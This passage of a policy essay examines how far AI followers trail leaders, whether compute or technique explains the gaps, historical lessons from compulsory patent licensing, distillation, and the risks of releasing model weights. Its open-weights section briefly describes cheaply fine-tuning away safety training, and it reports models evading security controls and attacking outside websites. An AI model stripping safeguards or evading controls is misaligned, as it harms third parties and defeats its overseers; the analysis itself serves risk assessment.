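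Government testers rated Kimi K3 less highly. Their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found the model significantly below the newest leading models on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* concluded that the result fits the earlier pattern of Chinese models improving quickly but staying behind. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall and probably six. He added that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now", because the technology was advancing faster.

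Kimi K3 may well be closer in fields other than cyber. But the headline claims are based mostly on public rankings, which have favoured followers before. A lead of four to six months fits the evidence from July better than one of a few weeks.

### Why public scores can hide a lead

Developers know what is in public benchmarks and can train for them. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them not public, found it level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models* compares separate sets of public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of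 that difference may arise because private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that may not run them well.

Saturation also hides leads. CAISI assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. If the leader's odds of success are always ten times the follower's, the leader solves a hard task 91% of the time when the follower solves it half the time, and an easy task 99.5% of the time when the follower solves it 95% of the time. The difference in ability is the same in both cases, but the gap in scores shrinks from 41 percentage points to less than five.

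This had happened in mathematics by mid-2026. On the three school competition tests that CAISI used, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the three American models all scored between 95% and 100%. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%.

Mythos Preview is also a restricted model, which Anthropic gave to selected partners before any public release. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship public model until June 2026, scored 38% on ExploitBench, so comparing GLM-5.2 only with Opus 4.8 would have shown less than half of its gap to Mythos Preview. However, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to the public, nearly matched Mythos Preview on the program translation test and beat it on a set of hacking puzzles.

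A restricted model can have effects long before rivals match it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and fix such flaws. The timing doesn't prove that the model caused the whole increase, but it suggests that a lead of a few months can be very valuable.

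Models that developers use only internally are even harder to assess, because outsiders may not know they exist. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why the delay before release matters. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and each sees the other's progress only after a fixed lag. A longer lag lets one firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. For example, if both have settled on half speed and one secretly switches to full speed, a six-month lag gives it a lead of three months of full-speed work before the other notices.

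AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not adjust its set-up to get the best out of them. This would make the lead over them look longer than it is. On balance, though, the measured leads between released models are more likely to be too short than too long.

### Does compute or technique explain the differences?

Spreading the leaders' methods should narrow the gap if better methods are why they are ahead. But if they are ahead because they have more compute, followers could learn all their methods and still be unable to use them at the same scale.

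*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate the two. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. The release period captures progress that all developers share, the developer captures a company's own technique, and the remaining variation is particular to each model.

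Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Shared improvements in method had only the effect of a 7.5-fold increase in compute. They conclude that no firm or country is likely to keep a dominant position without better access to compute than its rivals.

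Their results also show large differences in technique, but mostly in techniques for making small models perform well. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show any advantage. Luck or experimentation also seems to matter a great deal. Even within one company, models near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. This variation may be one reason first place changes so often.

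The 80–90% figure may not settle the question. GPT-4 came out four months before Llama 2 70B and scores 13 points higher on Epoch's index. Compute grew about 190-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, using Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, rather than the 5,000-fold measured from Llama 2 70B. Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When they added these models, they found that progress at the frontier depended less on scale.

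More importantly, the figure is about how the best models improved over two years, not why one developer is ahead of another today. When Mertens and colleagues compared models with each other, compute explained 32% of the differences across the whole sample and 45% among major developers. Company technique explained between 14% and 34%, depending on the sample.

The compute estimates that Epoch AI lists alongside its index show how unequal developers are, and how little that sometimes matters.

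| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

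The Chinese developers used about a tenth as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-5, and about a hundredth as much as xAI used for Grok 4. Yet Alibaba's model scored within two points of Grok 4 in the same month. Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points above GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the compute. Epoch calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the scores have the weaknesses of all public benchmarks. Some followers also train on the outputs of leading models (distillation), so they benefit from the compute used to train those models. The table covers only the training of finished models, so it doesn't show who has the most compute for experiments or for serving customers.

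Even with these reservations, developers with so little compute probably could not stay within a year of the leaders unless methods were spreading quickly. But none of the Chinese developers in the table has ranked first on the index; only American developers have. Shared know-how seems to have kept followers within a few months of the leaders, and more compute would probably let more of them compete for the lead.

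The value of know-how also depends on compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with modest compute catch up as hardware and methods improve for everyone. It notes evidence that many improvements in method help more when a developer has more compute, so publishing such an improvement could help the leader most. In this model, catching up takes longer if leaders keep more of their advances secret, but it still happens eventually as long as some shared progress continues.

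### Is AI-assisted research starting to widen the leads?

Developers already use AI systems to write code and run experiments. If the leader has the best system for this work, that advantage could start the feedback loop that Yudkowsky expected to turn a modest lead into dominance.

Released models show no clear sign so far that leads are growing. AISI's cyber figures fell between 2025 and mid-2026, and CAISI's fell from eight months to six between April and June. Epoch's average for open-weight models rose from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026, but that one-month change is smaller than the difference between Epoch's two definitions.

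A moderate effect would be hard to see this early. If AI assistance made the leader's research 20% faster than its nearest rival's, a four-month lead would grow to about 6.4 months after a year. That 2.4-month increase is only slightly larger than the two-month gap between the results of Epoch's generous and strict tests. The flat figures are therefore good evidence against an explosive advantage in released models, but only weak evidence against one that grows slowly.

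A company's own account of how much research its AI systems do doesn't establish the size of its lead either. Suppose the systems do a quarter of the work instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. Research then goes a third faster. If a rival's systems instantly do a fifth of its work, its research goes a quarter faster, and the leader gains less than one month a year on it. (If staff use the time they save to speed up the remaining work, both companies gain more.) The difference between the two companies' speeds is what matters for dominance, and it stays small while rivals can build or buy AI systems of similar quality. It could grow quickly if the leader kept its best system to itself.

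To show that a leader was pulling away, repeated measurements would need to find its lead over the next-best developer growing in months, on tests that neither developer had seen. An increase from six weeks to three months and then to six months within a year would be strong evidence. A widening gap in index points would not be enough, because the gap in points can grow while the lead in time stays the same. A long period in first place would not be enough either, because a developer can stay first with only a narrow lead, as OpenAI did in early 2026.

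Measurements of the lead would also have to include internal models. A leader that stopped releasing its best systems would seem to be losing its lead on every public index, even if its real lead was growing. Independent testers with access to those systems could record when each one first reached a given level of capability, and compare that date with the release date of the first rival model to reach the same level.

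## Does sharing know-how close the gap, and what does it do to innovation?

Shared know-how usually helps others innovate, but it doesn't necessarily weaken the leader. In 1956 the US government made the telephone monopoly Bell license its patents for free. Newcomers in many industries built on them, but Bell continued to dominate telephone equipment for decades.

Know-how can reach an AI developer's rivals in six main ways, and each leaves something behind.

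| Channel | What rivals get | What they still lack | What opens or closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Ideas and general methods | Compute, data, and skills nobody wrote down | Conditions on research funding, and companies' own secrecy |
| Open weights | A working model they can run and modify | The data, recipe and compute to train its successor | Mostly the developer's choice, though governments can subsidise or restrict releases |
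| Compulsory licensing | A legal right to use patented inventions | Unpatented know-how, and customers | Courts and competition authorities, which can also order the sharing of data |
| Movement of staff | Practical skill, and knowledge of what failed | Compute, data and code | The law on non-compete clauses and trade secrets |
| Shared standards | Products that work together, so customers can switch | The ability to build an equally good model | Standards bodies and government purchasing |
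| Distillation | Some of a model's abilities | The methods for going beyond that model | Terms of service, account checks, and limits on what the model displays |

None of the six supplies compute. Suppose a leader trains with ten times as much compute as a follower and uses it three times as efficiently. If these advantages multiply, the leader has 30 times the follower's effective compute, which is a lead of nearly 18 months if effective compute grows tenfold a year for both. Learning all of the leader's methods would still leave the follower 12 months behind. Chinese developers with about a tenth of OpenAI's compute have stayed less than 12 months behind, so they may be using compute more efficiently than the leader or gaining a lot from distillation.

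### What happened when Bell had to share

The US government sued in 1949 to separate the Bell telephone companies from their manufacturer, Western Electric, which made over 90% of the country's telephone equipment. The Defense Department lobbied against a break-up because it relied on Bell's research arm, Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor. In January 1956 the two sides agreed to a consent decree (a settlement that a court enforces). Bell had to license its existing patents without royalties and stay out of every business except telecommunications. The licensing requirement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents, and 58% of them had their main use outside telecommunications.

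*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared 4,533 of these patents with about 70,000 others from the same years and fields that inventors had cited equally often before 1949. A new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on, so citations are a rough measure of follow-on innovation. Citations to the two groups followed similar trends until 1954. From 1955, when companies could already anticipate the settlement, other companies cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year instead of the expected 0.115, an increase of 17%. Across all the freed patents, that adds up to roughly 940 extra citations by 1960.

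After the decree, young, small firms and individual inventors cited Bell's patents 32% more, and everyone else only 6% more. Bell had previously preferred to swap licences, which disadvantaged anyone with few patents to offer. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT already had such deals with Bell, and they did not start citing its patents more, so a general boom in electronics is unlikely to explain the result.

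Almost none of the extra citations came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. The published version by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) reports the same pattern. This is probably because free patents did not bring customers. Bell's operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A witness told Congress that it was "rather a useless thing" to be allowed to make a patented product with nowhere to sell it.

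This explanation assumes that free patents would otherwise have helped telecommunications about as much as other industries. Watzinger and colleagues considered whether the field had run out of ideas, but Bell's own telecommunications patenting showed no sign of slowing.

The transistor is a useful comparison because Bell shared it earlier and more thoroughly. While the lawsuit was pending, Bell began licensing the transistor on standard terms in 1952. Over 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium that included a visit to a transistor factory, and 30 companies then paid $25,000 each as an advance on royalties. From 1953, citations to transistor-related patents were 52% higher than expected. They did not jump again in 1956, when the royalties fell to zero. Watzinger and colleagues warn against attributing the whole 52% to Bell's sharing, because inventors would probably have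 worked on the transistor anyway. But the timing suggests that access and teaching mattered more than the price.

### What patents leave out

American chemical firms got access to German inventions with much less teaching. During the First World War, the United States confiscated over 4,500 enemy-owned chemical patents, mostly German, and it licensed 727 of them to American firms between 1919 and 1926. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) compares 336 narrow fields of chemistry that contained a licensed patent with about 6,900 that did not. American inventors patented 20–25% more in the licensed fields after the war than they otherwise would have. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such increase.

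The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, partly because the patents gave incomplete instructions. The German firm BASF had left critical details out of its patent application for the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air. American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate the process. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated patent and failed.

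Firms seem to have learned the missing details by doing the work. Moser and Voena found that the chemical company Du Pont's own licences raised its later patenting about four times as much as other firms' licences did.

An eight-year delay would make licensing useless against an AI leader whose best model is out of date within months. AI developers can learn faster, since they can test many ideas in days without first building a chemical plant. But patents protect less of what matters in AI. *Old Moats for New Models*, a 2024 economic analysis by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, argues that leading developers rely much more on secrecy and unwritten skill than on patents. A decree like Bell's would therefore release little unless it also covered weights, training methods and technical help.

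### People who take know-how with them

Some of the skill needed to build a large model is closer to craft than to textbook science. Staff learn largely by trial and error which design to choose, how to clean the data and what to do when a training run goes wrong. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with early genetic engineering, where the science was public but for years the technique spread only as fast as the pioneers could train apprentices.

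Hiring is the most direct way to acquire such skill. Gordon Teal, who had improved the transistor's performance, left Bell in 1953 for Texas Instruments, then a small company. William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, left in 1956 to start his own company in what became Silicon Valley.

Departing staff did not cause the rise in citations to Bell's patents, however. Watzinger and colleagues identified 4,477 former Bell employees and the people they later invented with. This group cited Bell patents less after the decree, while unconnected inventors cited them more. People with Bell connections could probably already use its technology, and the decree gave outsiders some of the same access. Policies that free staff to change employers and policies that force licensing may therefore partly substitute for each other.

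The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). He found that rivals usually learned of a decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and usually knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Even with that knowledge, copying a product takes time and money. Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner found in 1981 that imitating a new product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. These figures are mostly about manufactured goods, so they are only a rough guide to software on private servers.

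Employers can slow this channel with non-compete clauses, which bar staff from joining or starting a rival for some time after they leave. Michigan began enforcing these clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) found that Michigan inventors then changed employers about 8% less often, relative to inventors in comparable states.

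Stricter enforcement of non-compete agreements, which makes staff less free to leave, has mixed effects on innovation, but they look negative overall. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei (2023) compared American states that changed their rules, and found that a typical increase in enforceability reduced patenting by 16–19% over the next ten years. Jessica Jeffers found that stricter enforcement led existing companies to invest more in equipment and other physical capital, but fewer new companies started up in knowledge-intensive industries. The extra investment does not seem to make up for the innovation lost elsewhere.

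The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule banning most non-competes nationwide in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect. The FTC abandoned its appeal in September 2025 and turned to challenging particular employers' agreements. The United States therefore had no general federal ban at the start of 2026, and state laws varied widely. California refuses to enforce nearly all non-competes, while a 2025 Florida law lets employers bind some highly paid staff for up to four years.

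California already bars most non-competes, so a national ban on them would change little for most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based there. A ban could matter more elsewhere. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year. Leads between the top developers often last only weeks, so after a year most of the specific secrets a departing employee takes would be stale, but their practical skill would still be useful.

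### What AI developers still share

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, data, training method and compute, citing competition and safety.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group at Stanford University started, scores developers on how much they disclose, including about data, compute and weights. Azoulay and colleagues report that in 2023 the median score among ten leading models was 37% and the highest was 54%. The average was 58% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, though the scores are only roughly comparable because the companies and questions changed between editions. In 2025 developers were especially secretive about training data and compute, which are among the things a developer trying to catch up would most like to know.

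Open weights have partly replaced published methods as the way knowledge spreads, and the leak of Meta's Llama model shows how quickly knowledge can spread this way. Meta announced Llama in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted them online. Within a month, outsiders had made versions that followed instructions, learned from human feedback or ran on much smaller computers. By the end of the year, according to Azoulay and colleagues, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants.

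These groups could adapt Llama, but few could have trained its successor. Meta planned to have 350,000 advanced chips by the end of 2024, which would have cost about $10 billion at retail prices. Someone who builds on an open model therefore still depends on its developer to make and release a better one.

Meta had been unusually open. With an earlier language model in 2022, it published the logbooks in which its engineers recorded what went wrong during training. Companies rarely write down such craft knowledge and give it away. But a company's reasons for openness can change. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open sourced. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, but not its flagship. By mid-2026 the open-weight models closest to the leaders came from Chinese developers.

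A government that wants more open weights can pay for them or buy from companies that release them. It can't easily reverse a release, which matters a great deal if people misuse the model.

Shared standards transfer much less technical ability. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which OpenAI and Google also adopted in 2025, is a common way to connect models to outside tools and data. A business that has connected its tools this way can switch models more easily, which makes it harder for the leader to keep its customers. But rivals learn nothing from the protocol about how to train a better model. This kind of standard covers only the connection, so developers remain free to build their models however they like.

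### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a trailing developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can do this without the strong model's weights or permission from that model's developer.

In its January 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model, DeepSeek found that a smaller model did better when trained on R1's answers than when trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training rewards the ones that succeed. After reinforcement learning, a model with 32 billion parameters solved 47% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model on answers from the much larger R1, it solved 73%. But DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits may require stronger base models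 and more reinforcement learning.

In early 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models on a large scale and using disguised or fraudulent accounts to get around their restrictions. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a follower's ability came from distillation rather than its own research. Training on another model's outputs is common practice, and the dispute is largely about whether that model's developer had allowed it.

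A follower that depends on distillation can't start until the leader's model is available. Suppose the leader uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and the follower then needs three months to collect its answers and train on them. The follower would be six months behind even if it copied perfectly, and it could overtake the leader only by adding something of its own.

The leader can also lengthen this delay by holding models back, checking who is using them, or showing less of how they reach their answers. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users and cited competitive advantage as one reason. A policy that tolerates distillation may therefore narrow the gap between released models while giving leaders a reason to release less.

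### If rivals can copy, why go first?

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a new model and makes $150 million a month in extra profit until rivals match it. It recovers the cost in nearly seven months. If rivals catch up after twelve months, the project makes $800 million. If they catch up after four, it loses $400 million, so a sensible company that expected this would not start the project.

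The usual reply is that the extra profit doesn't disappear on the day that rivals catch up. Some customers stay because they have built their work around the first product, and the company may already have the computers, sales staff and reputation to serve them. If these advantages preserve a third of the extra profit for another eight months, the developer in the four-month case makes back the missing $400 million and breaks even. (All these figures are illustrative.)

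Copying can also increase innovation. Watzinger and colleagues describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit in which licensing lets laggards catch up with the leader. Firms that are level compete harder to get ahead, which speeds up research, but a new leader keeps its profits for less time, which slows research down. The overall result depends on which effect is stronger.

Owners of the German patents lost control of them in the American market, which allows a fairly direct test of whether such a loss discourages invention. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) examines 79,591 German chemical patents from 1900 to 1930. After 1918, German inventors applied for about three more patents a year in each field where the United States had licensed their patents than the trend in other fields would suggest, an increase of 28%.

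Some of the extra patents may have been defensive and of little value. Germany charged steep and rising fees to keep a patent in force, so Baten and colleagues repeated the count using only patents whose owners had paid for at least five years, and found an increase of 17%. Patenting in the licensed fields may already have been growing slightly faster before 1918, which would make both figures somewhat too high. But American firms had tended to license inventions in war-related fields such as dyes and explosives, which had excess capacity after the war, and this would make the figures too low.

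Bell did not cut back either. Its follow-on work on its own patents fell slightly, but by less than other companies' work increased. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960 and 15,000 in 1965. The clearest change was that Bell moved its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter.

These are good reasons to doubt that sharing always kills the incentive to innovate. But both cases were gentler than a permanent rule that AI developers must share everything they discover:

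- Both measures applied to inventions that already existed. Bell could still charge reasonable royalties on patents issued after the decree, and these were not much lower than its old ones.
- Bell was a regulated monopoly that could expect a steady return on its investment, so it had little reason to spend less on research.
- German inventors lost control of their patents only in the United States, and only because of a war. They kept their German patents and had no reason to expect that their next inventions would suffer the same fate.

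Once Bell knew that only patents issued before the decree would be free, it began delaying its pending applications so that they would be issued afterwards and it could charge royalties on them. For the same reason, an AI developer facing a similar rule would probably keep more of its best work secret.

The German increase was also strongest in fields that had previously had little competition. This fits the common finding that innovation is highest at intermediate levels of competition. A monopolist has little reason to innovate quickly, while firms in a very crowded market earn too little to pay for research. The top AI developers already overtake each other often, so more competition would spur them less than it did the large German chemical companies. Sharing is more likely to speed up innovation if one developer has pulled clearly ahead and slowed down.

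So far, leading AI developers have kept investing in being first even though followers catch up within months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025 with over 20 times as much compute as OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier. But some of this spending may happen because investors believe the final prize will be enormous and one company may keep it. If a policy convinced them that nobody could keep the prize, they might well spend less.

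### Can a leader share its models and stay dominant?

The advantages that protect an innovator's reward also limit how much sharing know-how can reduce dominance. Economists call these advantages complementary assets, meaning the things a company needs besides the invention itself to make a product people will pay for.

Azoulay and colleagues list six assets that complement an AI model: compute for training, the capacity to serve many users, safety procedures, the ability to measure performance, private training data, and feedback from users that improves the model. They argue that a company that controls enough of these can give away its model and still keep most of its market. Similarly, the patents on synthetic insulin formulations expired over two decades ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate sales. Google's Android operating system is nominally open, yet hardly any companies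 have used it to enter the market for phone operating systems.

They expected AI start-ups to be mostly confined to building applications on models that a few large companies control. An open model from one of those companies could even reinforce this, since a free model leaves less profit for anyone else who trains one. They were wary of making companies license their models, because this could discourage further research in a young industry. They preferred to encourage access for smaller firms and researchers, for instance through agreements that public research funders negotiate on behalf of many users.

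The Llama leak fits their argument. It prompted a burst of work on open models, but people kept adopting the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Later events fit it less well. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have trained strong models of their own with far less compute than the American leaders, so the assets on the list have not stopped other developers from training such models. Those assets may still determine who earns the money, and who can afford to serve a billion users or run the largest experiments.

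This makes sharing a better remedy for a capability gap than for market power. It works best when rivals already have enough compute to use what they learn and a way to reach customers. If they have neither, open weights may leave them in the position of the telephone manufacturers who gained free use of Bell's patents in 1956 but had almost nobody to sell to. The government sued Bell again in 1974 over much the same conduct, and the equipment market opened to competition only after the break-up of 1983.

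## When does sharing put dangerous capabilities in more hands?

Releasing a model's weights stops one developer from keeping the model's abilities to itself, but also gives those abilities to criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse and close accounts. Once it has released the weights, it can't recall the copies, see what people do with them or make anyone install a fix.

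A developer that releases a model's weights can't keep its safeguards in place. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several experiments that did this. One group of researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing, and another group needed only about a hundred training examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Once someone reposts a version without safeguards, ordinary users don't need the skill to remove them.

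### What should a developer be open about?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the wider trade-off in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He treated openness as several separate choices, because a developer can, for example, publish its safety methods without publishing its code. He thought almost any kind of openness was desirable in the short run, since it spreads useful technology, but he was unsure whether a rule forcing companies to share would speed up research or slow it down. His judgements about the long run varied much more from one kind of openness to another.

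| What the developer shares | Effect as AI approaches or passes human ability |
|---|---|
| Source code and scientific results | Brings competitors closer together, so the leader can't slow down without losing its place |
| Data | Removes one of the two main differences left between developers who share their algorithms (the other is compute) |
| Safety techniques | Good, as long as they reveal little else |
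| Capabilities and forecasts | Helps society prepare and governments intervene, but may intensify the race |
| Goals and governance | Good, because rivals who would gain from the winner's success have less reason to cut corners |

(Bostrom did not judge data separately, so that row follows from his remarks about competition.)

His main worry was that some safety work may be possible only after the rest of the system is finished. If that work takes six months, a developer with a year's lead can do it and still be first, but one with a month's lead would have to give up that lead, perhaps to someone less careful. The same problem arises if a safe system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one.

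Bostrom accepted that openness makes it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI, but he described a case in which it could make this more likely. Suppose a large group and a small one are racing to build an AI that requires three discoveries, which arrive at random, and the small group makes them a ninth as fast. If each group has to make all three, the small group wins less than 1% of the time. If they share the first two and race only for the third, it wins 10% of the time. So if one last insight is enough for dominance, openness gives more small groups a chance at it. If compute matters more than insight, openness favours whoever already has the money to buy compute.

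Bostrom also considered starting open and closing later, which would bring the early benefits of openness without the later risks. But nobody can rely on a promise to share if the developer is free to break it. OpenAI, which he mentioned for building openness into its brand, had become secretive by the time of GPT-4.

The answer also depends on what someone values. Openness probably speeds AI up a little, which helps people who would otherwise die before its benefits arrive. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care much more about whether the transition goes safely, and Bostrom thought closer competition probably made a safe transition less likely.

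Most of his analysis was about code and ideas. Misuse becomes a concern sooner with model weights, because people who download them can use the model without the data or compute needed to train it.

### The balance between attack and defence

The danger of sharing a technology widely depends largely on whether it helps attackers more than defenders. Bostrom's example was a cheap engineered microbe that could devastate the natural environment and would be too expensive for anyone to guard against. If each group able to make it has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing it in a given year, through malice or accident, the yearly chance of at least one release is about 1% with ten groups and 63% with a thousand. Giving every group the microbe does not help, because having it does not protect a group from another group's release.

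Software is more favourable to defenders. A company can search its own code with the same model an attacker would use, and one patch protects everyone who installs it. But the defender has to find the flaw first and get the patch installed, while the attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

These differences suggest treating biology more cautiously than cyber. They also mean that the order in which people get access can matter as much as how many get it.

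### How much does one release add?

Attackers already have search engines, textbooks and older models, so *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that from existing technology, closed models or another baseline. If ten attacks would succeed this year without the release and twelve would succeed with it, the marginal risk is two attacks, even if the attackers use the new model in all twelve.

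How much a new open-weight model adds to an attacker's capabilities depends heavily on which model it is compared with. If a closed model refuses dangerous requests and its owner bans people who keep making them, the fair comparison is the best model already available without those controls. The new model may be much better than that one, even if it only matches the closed model.

Small increases in risk can also compound. If each release raises the risk by 10% over the one before, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6, even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn about this kind of compounding in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

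Tse and colleagues would test models less the further they are behind the best closed ones. This saves effort, but it could fail when the leaders are improving quickly, because a model a year behind them can still be the first that lets an attacker do something new. A fixed threshold for dangerous ability would catch such a model, but one that moves with the leaders might not.

### Biology

In 2024, many people argued that the marginal risk was low. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) argued that AI did little to help people make biological weapons, because they also need specialised materials and laboratory work. That year, the US government's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but that the government should be ready to act if capabilities grew.

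The argument about materials still has force, but the claim that models offer little useful knowledge looks much weaker. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Early trials found that AI gave people little or no advantage over the internet alone, but in a later Anthropic trial, models without the usual safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon.

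Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent and the reasoning version of GPT-5. These safeguards include filters on what users ask and what the model answers. The filters run on the developer's computers, so someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without them.

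None of this shows that a novice with an open model could make a weapon. Equipment, regulated materials and practical skill remain serious obstacles, and researchers can't legally test the whole process, so it's very uncertain how much open release increases the risk. But a release can't be undone and the possible harm is enormous, so it's reasonable to put the burden of proof on the developer.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it fine-tuned them for harmful uses, as an attacker might, and reported that they still did not reach its threshold for high capability. Tse and colleagues recommend this sort of test for any frontier release. Such a test is much more informative than testing the model with its safeguards on, though a determined attacker may later find a better method than the testers did.

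Specialised biological tools are already very open. In one survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23% of the best tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those, or about one in seven of all the best tools, were fully open source. A new open language model may add little for an expert who can already use such tools, but it could help people who can't use them.

### Cyber attacks

The evidence of misuse is stronger for cyberattacks. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This shows that attackers find open models useful, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without one, which a marginal-risk estimate would require.

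Safeguards did not get in the way when AISI tested open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again. An attempt on AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far as the others, but an attacker could try about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. (The simulated networks had no active defenders, so all the models would probably do worse against a well-run company.)

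AISI treats the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. If finding and fixing a flaw takes three months and users take another three to install the patch, a seven-month lead leaves a month to spare. With a four-month lead, attackers get the capability two months before most users are protected. A longer lead for closed developers would give defenders more time, but it would also widen the gap that Hanson wanted to narrow.

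AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the leader can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long.

Closed models can be dangerous too. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that there were no reports of AI systems carrying out complete real-world attacks on their own. But that summer, according to Ding and Anderson, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their own models had evaded security controls and attacked outside websites. Withholding the weights did not prevent these attacks, because the models were running inside the companies that built them.

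### The case for openness

People who favour openness often doubt that a few companies will find and fix their own mistakes. Tse and colleagues point out that outsiders who have a model's weights can check its developer's claims, look for hidden biases and do safety research that is impossible through a chat window. AISI uses open models for some of its safety research. Bostrom thought outside scrutiny might help safety more than capability, because it's easier to fool yourself about whether a system is safe than about whether it works.

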